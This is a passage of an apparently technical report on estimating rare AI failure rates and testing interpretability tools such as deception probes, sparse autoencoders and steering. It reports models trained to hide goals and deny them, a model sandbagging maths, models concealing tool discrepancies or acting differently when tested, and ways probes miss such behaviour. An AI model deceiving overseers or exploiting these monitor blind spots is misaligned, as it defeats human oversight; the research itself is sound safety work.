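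Researchers could validate the method by training a model to behave differently in tests and in use, then steering it during a test to see whether it behaves as it does in use. Since they would already know how the model behaves in use, a failure would count against the method. A success would be weaker evidence in its favor, because differences trained in deliberately may not resemble those that arise naturally.

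Until someone shows that steering makes a model behave in tests as it does in use, a steered failure rate is better treated as a stress test than as an estimate of *r*₀. If misbehaviour stays at zero when the model is steered along several directions, a hidden difference between tests and use is less likely, provided that steering really reduced the model's suspicion that it was being tested. If misbehaviour rises, the assessor learns what to look for in real sessions. Anthropic also bases its confidence in its tests on its earlier models, which have behaved after release broadly as the tests led it to expect. For the coding agent, the company could apply the Mythos 5 results by searching its session logs for cases where the agent notes that it lacks approval and then proceeds anyway.

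## Can internal measurements yield probabilities?

An assessor needs a rate to compare a risk with the tolerable level, even for failures that no test has produced. Suppose the company would tolerate the coding agent destroying the only copy of its billing system once in a century. At one million sessions a year, that is one failure in 100 million sessions. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million sessions without a failure, or 300 years of use, to support that rate by testing. A developer whose model answers a billion requests a day would see a failure this rare about ten times a day. The rate may also rise, because a change in the inputs a model receives can make its worst behaviour much more likely, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

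Researchers have tried to get such numbers by extrapolating from outputs, by estimating from the model's internals, and by proof.

### Extrapolating from outputs

An ordinary test records whether a reply was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. The coding agent may pass a test on two requests to tidy a folder, even if it would do damage once in 1,000 attempts at the first and once in a billion at the second. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high these will go as the number of queries grows.

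They first convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions the top of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

with *a* negative. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, and undoing the conversion gives

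−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *Q*(*n*) is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries, *k* = −1/*a* and *C* = e^(*b*/*a*). For example, suppose −ln *Q* is 12 for the worst query in 100 and 9 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75, so it should be about 5.06 for the worst in 100,000. The elicitation probability would then have risen from 6 in a million to about 0.6%.

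The researchers tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using queries for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value fit.

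Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. Reading those probabilities requires grey-box access but not access to activations. In a smaller experiment that needed only outputs, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

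This is good evidence that outputs alone can support forecasts over two orders of magnitude, and it sets the baseline that internal methods have to beat. But the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that the ten highest scores already follow the same curve as more extreme scores. A sleeper agent would violate the second assumption if its trigger were missing from the test set, because the highest scores would then form a smooth curve unrelated to the backdoor.

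In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also applied an output-only method to more recent models. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce replies that use excessive computing resources. They used another language model to define a distribution of prompts, then concentrated their tests on prompts that gave progressively worse results. The probabilities apply to that artificial distribution, so they are suitable for comparing models but are not rates for real users.

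### Importance sampling by hand

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on a dangerous situation and still estimate the real failure rate. They draw cases from a distribution *q* in which failures are common, then weight each failure by how much rarer its case is in the real distribution *p*:

estimate = average over all tests of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × (1 if *x* fails, 0 if not)

In the earlier example, the coding agent tidies a folder with a colleague's unsaved work in 0.1% of all sessions, and it does damage in 4% of those. Suppose the testers run 3,000 sessions and set up this situation in half of them.

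| Situation | Share in real use (*p*) | Share in tests (*q*) | Weight (*p*/*q*) | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a folder with unsaved work | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1,500 | 60 |
| Everything else | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 1,500 | 0 |

The estimate is 60 × 0.002 ÷ 3,000 = 0.00004, or 40 in a million, which is correct. In 3,000 ordinary sessions, the testers would probably have seen no failures.

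If the agent had also failed once in the second row, the estimate would have risen to about 700 in a million, because that failure's weight is so large. If another situation is dangerous but too rare to turn up among the 1,500 other tests, the estimate will usually be too low, and the results won't show that anything is missing. The method therefore depends on the testers choosing *q* well, and the model's internals can help them do so.

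### Gradients and fitted activations

Wu and Hilton, at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied a simplified problem, estimating how often a small transformer ranks one particular token highest when given random input tokens. The token stands in for a harmful output. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They compared four estimators with plain sampling.

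Two of the methods use importance sampling. They choose *q* with the help of gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input would raise the target token's logit:

- Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) draws each input token separately, with *q*(token) proportional to *p*(token) × exp(*s*/*T*). Here *s* is the gradient's estimate of how much that token, in that position, would raise the target's logit, and *T* sets how strongly to favour such tokens.
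- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) makes a random walk through whole inputs, with *q*(*x*) proportional to *p*(*x*) × exp(target logit on *x*/*T*). It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods do not search for a failing input. They use activation extrapolation, which means fitting a distribution to what happens inside the model on ordinary inputs and reading the rare event off its tail:

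- Gaussian logit difference (GLD) records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates the chance of the gap closing as Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation, after rescaling, into a part *a* along a direction that favours the target and a remainder *b*. It then combines every *a* with every *b*, so *n* inputs give *n*² artificial activations, and counts the share that would produce the target.

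A small error in σ can greatly change the probability estimated from a bell curve. If μ = −10 and σ = 2, the estimate is Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. If σ is really 2.2, the probability is almost ten times higher. The curve is fitted to ordinary inputs, where a 10% error in σ would be hard to notice.

Both families of methods outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, though all the models were small, with one, two and four layers.

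The ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no failing input. Their scoring formula could not handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted using the true probabilities. An assessor would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark on the same three models with a score that accepts zeros, and the activation methods performed better.

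They also added a method that splits a rare event into easier steps. A one-in-a-million event can be reached through six stages, each of which happens one time in ten given the stage before:

*P*(event) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2 given stage 1) × …

Here the stages are activations that bring the target token progressively closer to first place. At each stage, the method discards the activations furthest from the target, copies the rest, and moves the copies around under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. The new method was the most accurate, or roughly tied with QLD, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to estimate too high, so an assessor of catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer it.

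All the activation methods can assign probability to activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harm.

### Steering a chat model towards failure

Importance sampling has gone further on chat models, where the rare event is a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. In Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model by steering it away from refusal, and sample replies from that. Each harmful reply then gets the weight

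probability of the reply under the original model ÷ probability under the steered model

The weights convert the steered model's rate into an estimate of the original model's rate, which logit difference amplification does not provide. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, the researchers can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens.

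The researchers tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When set to always pick the most likely token, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from this kind of repeated sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

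That is a real saving, but 10,000 samples cannot check an estimate much below one in 10,000. The paper gives a probability of 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, which is too small to confirm by sampling. One paraphrase also raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%, so an estimate for a single prompt is of little use without a sample of the ways people might phrase it. To address this, Angell and colleagues fed their estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests into an extreme value forecast, which predicted the worst-case risk for the other 70% well. Internal evidence here improves the inputs to the forecast of Jones and colleagues, who had suggested importance sampling to reduce the computation it needs.

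Methods that need no steering may reduce the advantage of internal access. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but periodically shifts its sampling toward unfinished replies that look likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports better efficiency than plain sampling on both small models and modern large ones.

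### Estimating without samples

ARC has since moved to simpler networks and a more ambitious goal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic network that alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. For example, if *x* and *y* are independent and each has variance 1, we can calculate without sampling that the weighted sum 2*x* + *y* has variance 5. The researchers use this kind of calculation to track the means, the covariances and some measures of departure from a bell curve from one layer to the next.

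In a test on rare events, the method estimated how often an output would pass a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. With about as much compute as drawing 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million with a relative error below 30%. With the same compute, plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. The researchers have accuracy guarantees only for that case, and they expect that estimating probabilities for trained networks would also require information about how training shaped the weights. Greater depth is also a problem, since some versions of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

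The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is continuing because of a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. As described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture is that a method using a network's structure can estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well. ARC's eventual plan, set out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to build an estimator for how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the research agenda an ambitious bet, which seems fair given how much random networks differ from language models.

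### Proving a bound

An estimate of how often a model fails can be too low, but a valid proof rules out that error for the inputs it covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. One valid proof is to run a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, but this quickly requires too much computation as inputs get longer.

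Shorter proofs rely on understanding the model. The researchers found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies what it attends to. This let them treat many inputs as a group. They assumed the worst possible value for anything their explanation left out.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
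| Separate the model's main parts and group similar inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group inputs by worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Replace further parts with cheap approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, but it shows only that the failure rate is at most 4.69%, when the real rate is 0.08%. A bound that loose would still be informative about a common failure, but it is useless for one that the company would tolerate only once in 100 million sessions.

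More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so better interpretability should help. The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. When the researchers approximated several of the model's matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound was trivial, although the actual error was small. They suggest settling for typical-case guarantees, which is close to what ARC does with random networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-ups from 2024 and 2025 and presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations of a model. This may be the more practical use of compact proofs for now.

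### Distance from a deployed model

The methods that use internals most heavily have so far worked only on the simplest models.

| Method | Models tested | What an assessor must assume to use it on the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from outputs (Jones and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other commercial models | Future sessions resemble the test set, and the extremes follow the fitted curve |
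| Importance sampling with steering (Angell and colleagues) | Five open chat models, single replies without written reasoning | The steered model fails in the same ways as the original, and an automated judge recognises the harm |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Transformers with one to four layers | The fitted distribution is right far into its tail, and one token can stand for the harm |
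| Calculation from weights (Wu and colleagues) | Untrained networks | Trained weights can be handled, and the inputs have a known formula |
| Proof (Gross and colleagues) | One-layer transformers on a toy task | Someone can define the harm and the inputs exactly, and explain nearly all of the model |

Steering could plausibly be the first internal method applied to a deployed frontier model, because the developer already has the model's weights and can sample replies. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to written reasoning and conversations, but did not test this. Applying it to a coding session would also require simulating the repository, and the importance weights would have to cover every action the agent took. The other internal methods need new research before anyone could apply them to such a model.

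### Why a probe score is not a probability of harm

A probe already works on large models and produces a number, so it may look like a shortcut. The toy probe in the first section gave a score of 1.2. The usual way to turn a score into a number between 0 and 1 is

1/(1 + e^(−score))

which here gives 0.77. This is not a 77% chance of harm, nor even a 77% chance that the agent is about to edit a file outside its task.

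The first problem is the mix of training examples. If half of the probe's training sessions contained such an edit, a probability of 0.77 can only be right for sessions with the same mix. If one real session in 1,000 contains such an edit, the odds of 3.3 to 1 that correspond to 0.77 have to be multiplied by 1/999, and the probability falls to about 0.33%.

Even the corrected number may be wrong, because training may have made the scores too extreme or not extreme enough. A probe is calibrated if about 0.33% of the sessions to which it assigns a probability of 0.33% have the property. To check this, the company would label a random sample of real sessions, group them by predicted probability, and compare the predictions in each group with the share of sessions that have the property. If the two differ, the company can refit the conversion from scores to probabilities. A high AUROC doesn't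 show that a probe is calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, cubing every score would change almost every probability but leave the AUROC the same.

Calibration is hardest for rare failures, which matter most here. To check a prediction of one in 100,000, the company would need several hundred thousand labelled sessions with that prediction just to see a few positive cases. For a hazard that has never occurred, it has no real positive cases and must use staged ones, whose scores may differ from those of real cases. Fitting a curve to ordinary scores and extrapolating would have the same problem as the bell curve, and would at best give the probability of a high score rather than of a failure.

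A calibrated probability would still refer to the edit and not the harm. Suppose that one such edit in ten damages a colleague's work and that the company, as before, fails to recover it one time in 20. The chance of permanent loss in the session is then

0.0033 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000017

or about 17 in a million.

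## How far can a single internal measurement be trusted?

Calibrating a probe does not help if the probe responds to something other than the property in its label. Researchers found this problem in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and redrew the maps. A map that shows what the network has learned should change a great deal, but some popular methods produced nearly the same map. The same kind of check works for newer tools, although probes, sparse autoencoders, verbalisers and steering each tend to fail in a different way.

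### Probes that respond to wording

Researchers have tested deception probes more thoroughly than most other probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one on activations from a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and could match that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all answers, whereas the written method first averaged the scores within each answer. When they followed the written method, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

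A lie-detection probe did much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the denial was false. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe's median score was 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but 0.52 on the trained liars. A second probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage, because the researchers had used that reasoning to choose the cases.

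Part of the first probe's loss came from its threshold. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold based on ordinary text no longer separated the two.

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In its hardest set, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, though it has shown elsewhere that it can answer it. A standard deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, which means it usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

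*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines what directions meant to detect deception respond to. The researchers built each direction by having models play honest and deceptive characters, then subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. Adding characters who falsely deny knowledge improved the ranking on the hardest set, but for the wrong reason. A direction built from the new characters alone flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", whether it was true or false. The researchers then kept only the Llama replies that used the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. On these replies, every direction built from characters scored within the range of 1,000 random directions at the model's middle layer.

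They also built a direction based on whether the model knew the answer. They put the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The equivalent test for the coding agent would compare sessions in which the agent issues the same command and only the file's owner differs.

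A probe can also fail when the information it needs is still present. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested one probe on four of the benchmark's sets, using a Mistral model. Its AUROC was 0.84 on the set where models pretend to be something they are not, but 0.13 on the set where they deny having hazardous knowledge. New probes, fitted separately to each set and applied to the model's state after a follow-up question, reached at least 0.82 on all four. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also describes probes that fail even though a different linear readout could recover the information.

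More varied training data may be the best remedy so far. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of lie detected that kind almost perfectly but missed lies told to please the user. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. Adding more examples without more variety is less reliable. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), performance on unfamiliar kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while performance on the familiar kind kept rising.

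In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for broad training. They used 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and larger probes that read several layers, and tested the probes on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight, so the earlier failure was not inherent to probes. However, a simpler measure that needs only grey-box access did about as well. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and to denying the lie, and its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

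A probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the threshold an assessor would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught half of the lies on any model. Developers should therefore report the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate, measured on kinds of deception absent from the probe's training data.

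Even an accurate probe may read a property that the model does not use. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always occur together, so only an intervention can show whether the probe's direction affects behaviour.

### Features that go missing

A sparse autoencoder may show no active feature for a concept that the model is representing. One cause is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. This can happen because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. In the coding agent, a feature for "someone else's file" might stay inactive on the billing system because a feature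 for billing code has absorbed those cases. To check for this, researchers can train a probe for the general concept and look for inputs where the probe's score is high but the feature is inactive.

A larger autoencoder may split a feature for "bank" into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is helpful, or into several that respond only to the word. An assessor who tracks only one of these features will undercount the concept. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, between 10% and 50% of features are almost never active.

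The set of features also depends on chance. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, often fewer than half of the features match. Common, clear concepts tend to reappear, but rare ones vary much more, which is a serious problem for hazard identification because the concept of interest may well be rare. Barez and colleagues recommend training with several starting points and reporting how many features recur. The features also depend on the training text. In the hidden-aim auditing game, the autoencoders trained on generic text had no feature for the belief behind the model's quirks.

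If the assessor already knows what to look for, a sparse autoencoder may add nothing to an ordinary probe. Moustafa and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on raw activations and on sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Averaged over four sets of lies, the AUROC was 0.50 with raw activations and 0.48 with features, no better than guessing. Probes fitted to each set separately averaged about 0.77 with either input. The features retained the relevant information but did not make it easier to find. Barez and colleagues suggest that probes and other methods trained on labelled examples may be more reliable for a specific concept, which leaves sparse autoencoders mainly for exploration.

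### Descriptions that are partly invented

Activation verbalisers produce false statements that sound as plausible as true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this using statements about the input text, which a grader can check. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. False statements were common, and further training did not make them rarer.

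The results support the researchers' practice of looking for recurring themes. Statements about the text's general theme were true more often than statements about details such as names and quotations, and true statements were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement also tended to make the reconstructed activation worse than deleting a false one did, but the results are too noisy to determine whether a single statement is true.

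These signs come from statements about the text, but an assessor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked against known answers. The best check available is then a second method. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. They also referred to deception, which an assessor could have recorded as a plan to mislead the user.

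But those references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took them as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy. A separate analysis, which traced how features had influenced the answer, confirmed that the model had relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool's.

Activation oracles, which are verbalisers that answer questions, can also pick up hints from the question. Simply rewording the questions raised or lowered the scores of the researchers' own oracles by about ten percentage points. One oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks. An assessor who asks an oracle whether the coding agent knew that a file belonged to a colleague should word the question in several ways and also ask it about sessions in which the file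 was the agent's own.

### Side effects of steering

Steering can change a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the direction's label. As described earlier, pushing Claude Mythos Preview either towards or away from a feature for unsafe code made it search less for credentials, but through different mechanisms. A large push in any direction may also disrupt the model, so Anthropic's tests of evaluation awareness included random directions as a control.

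Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random direction as a control in a small steering experiment on Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took a verbaliser's description of the activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model along the difference between the original and edited versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when steered along the random direction, and it still always answered with a number.

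This is good evidence that the direction carried information about the reward, but weaker evidence about the model's general behaviour, because the original effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. A random control cannot show whether an effect will hold in other settings. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the test with different steering strengths and paraphrased prompts.

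They also propose a measure of side effects:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| ÷ sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

Suppose steering reduces the coding agent's edits to other people's files by 6 percentage points, increases refusals by 9 points and reduces completed tasks by 15. The specificity, which is the target behaviour's share of the total measured change, is 6/(6 + 9 + 15) = 0.2. The agent may be editing fewer of these files only because it is doing less work. The specificity also depends on which other behaviours the researchers measure as controls, so they should choose them before they see the results.

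### What a clean scan covers

A confirmed finding can establish a hazard even if the tool that led to it is unreliable. If a feature points engineers to a situation in which the coding agent overwrites a colleague's branch, and they reproduce the damage on disposable copies, the tool's earlier false leads no longer matter. A scan that finds nothing has no such confirmation, so it is evidence only about hazards the tool would probably have detected in the situations the assessor examined.

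Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that they trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. With customers on the free tier, the model behaved like the original. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest ones. The likelihood ratios are

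flag: 0.94/0.02 = 47

no flag: 0.06/0.98 ≈ 0.06

A flag and the absence of one are both informative here, since a false denial is about 16 times less likely than an honest one to go unflagged. When the system prompt identified a free user, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials of the same goal, again with 2% false alarms. False and honest denials were then equally likely to be flagged, so neither result helps the assessor distinguish them.

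The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may in effect believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe's result was correct for that conversation, but an assessor who tested the model only as a free user would wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probes may miss a harmful persona that is inactive during pre-release tests.

A measurement can also miss a problem because of the layer or tokens it reads. In the hidden-aim auditing game, a verbaliser trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint described the planted belief about reward models, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would commit blackmail, descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens per response showed less awareness of the test than the model's own text did, apparently because few of those tokens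 came from the part where the model discussed the test.

An assessor who reports that a scan found nothing should state which layers, tokens, situations and kinds of behaviour it covered, and the tool's detection rate on known cases of each kind. Training a model against a measurement can make the measurement unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid the signal while keeping the behaviour.

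### A protocol for validating a finding

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability results on five dimensions. The table applies them to a probe meant to detect when the coding agent is about to edit someone else's file.

| Dimension | What it measures | Test for the coding agent's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to part of a model matches the effect of changing that part | Suppress the probe's direction and check whether behaviour changes most in the sessions with the highest scores |
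| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the finding accounts for | Check whether the probe covers deletions, overwrites and changes to branches, including in unfamiliar repositories |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that should not matter | Retrain the probe on different samples and reword the users' requests |
| Causal validity | Whether the identified part is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Remove the direction, then add it in harmless sessions; compare both results with random directions and check for effects on other behaviours |
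| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict or fix the model's behaviour | Ask engineers to predict the agent's next action with and without the score |

The recommended procedure has five steps. The assessor first fixes the model, layers, behaviour and success criteria, then chooses baselines such as random directions, single neurons and simple probes. Next, the assessor applies the method with different random seeds and settings, and measures all five dimensions. Finally, the assessor reports every result, including failures, behaviour the finding does not explain and any baseline that performed as well as the method.

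The tests a measurement needs depend on how it will be used. For an alarm, completeness and stability matter more than causal validity, but a claim that retraining removed the tendency needs the causal tests too. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the full procedure may require too many resources for large studies, that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that a method can do well on one task and poorly on another. The company would have to repeat at least part of the validation for each hazard.

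They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. In their view, the field currently rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. This risk may be greatest with verbalisers, because anyone can read a fluent paragraph about what a model is thinking, and few readers will check it.

Whether an imperfect tool is worth using depends on how much an assessor needs from it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of many tools in an audit, where a moderate signal is enough even if it tracks general misbehaviour rather than lying. The strong hope is that a detector could support statements such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". They think the weak hope is plausible but that current methods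 are far from achieving the strong one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have since improved on the detectors used to reach that verdict, but their free-tier result is still a reason to doubt the strong hope. A probe that catches half of the coding agent's damaging edits could help the company decide which sessions to read first, but a lack of alerts from it could not justify removing the hazard from the log.

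## How can internal and behavioural evidence be combined?

An imperfect measurement is more useful when an assessor pairs it with evidence that tends to fail in other cases. Assessors can combine internal and behavioural evidence in four ways: internal findings can suggest new tests, internal analysis can explain odd behaviour, one classifier can use scores from both sources, and both can update a single probability that a hazard exists.

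Assessors can safely use even an unreliable interpretability tool to suggest tests or explanations, because an experiment then confirms or refutes the suggestion. If they instead combine internal and behavioural evidence into a single score or probability, there is no such check, so they need to know how often both kinds of evidence are wrong about the same case.

### Internal findings that suggest tests

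The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on varied inputs and record which features are active, or what a verbaliser describes.
2. Turn a finding into a guess about a situation and what the model would do in it.
3. Write tests for that situation, and matching tests that leave out the suspected trigger.
4. Compare the failure rates, and record the hazard as confirmed if the difference can be reproduced.

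In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues describe how a sparse autoencoder helped the agent in this way to find one model's bias against AI regulation. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until it saw that the model's scepticism was selective. If the lead had been false, the agent would have wasted only a few questions.

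This works only if the scan's inputs activate the relevant part of the model. Another target model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. The tools that read activations ran on 50 generic prompts, which probably never suggested that the user worked at Anthropic. A black-box tool that had the model write the user's next message did much better, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An assessor could also use a tool like this to generate inputs for the internal scan.

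To estimate the hazard's rate in use, the assessor still has to weight the results by how common the situation is.

### Internal analysis that explains odd behaviour

Behavioural evidence can also guide the search for internal evidence. The assessor starts with an unexpected behaviour, reproduces it, and finds the most similar case in which it does not occur. Comparing the model's activations in the two cases may suggest a cause. The assessor then changes the suspected cause, by steering the model or correcting its training data, and checks whether the behaviour goes away. Investigators can follow the same steps after an incident.

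Combining internal and behavioural evidence is worth the effort mainly when the cause of a behaviour is not visible in the prompt. If a coding agent overwrites a branch whenever it meets a locked file, an engineer can find that out faster by unlocking the file and rerunning the session. Karvonen and colleagues found that internal tools did not improve predictions about causes that were visible in the prompt.

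Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned a model that other researchers had trained to underperform at maths and to deny it. The denials looked like lies, but the probe's AUROC was only 63%. Either the probe had failed or the model did not believe, in that conversation, that it had a goal of underperforming. Evidence from activation oracles supported the second explanation, and the probe's AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Editing the prompt alone would not have explained the low AUROC. If a model lies about a goal, an assessor can look for the lie, but if the model is unaware of the goal, questioning it won't help until something in the context brings the goal out.

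### One classifier for both kinds of score

A developer who has to judge thousands of transcripts can't investigate each one. Instead, a text monitor and a probe can each score every transcript, and a weighted average combines the scores:

combined score = α × text score + (1 − α) × probe score

The developer puts both scores on the same scale, chooses α using labelled examples, and sets a threshold that gives an acceptable false alarm rate. Finally, the developer tests the combination on kinds of misbehaviour absent from those examples.

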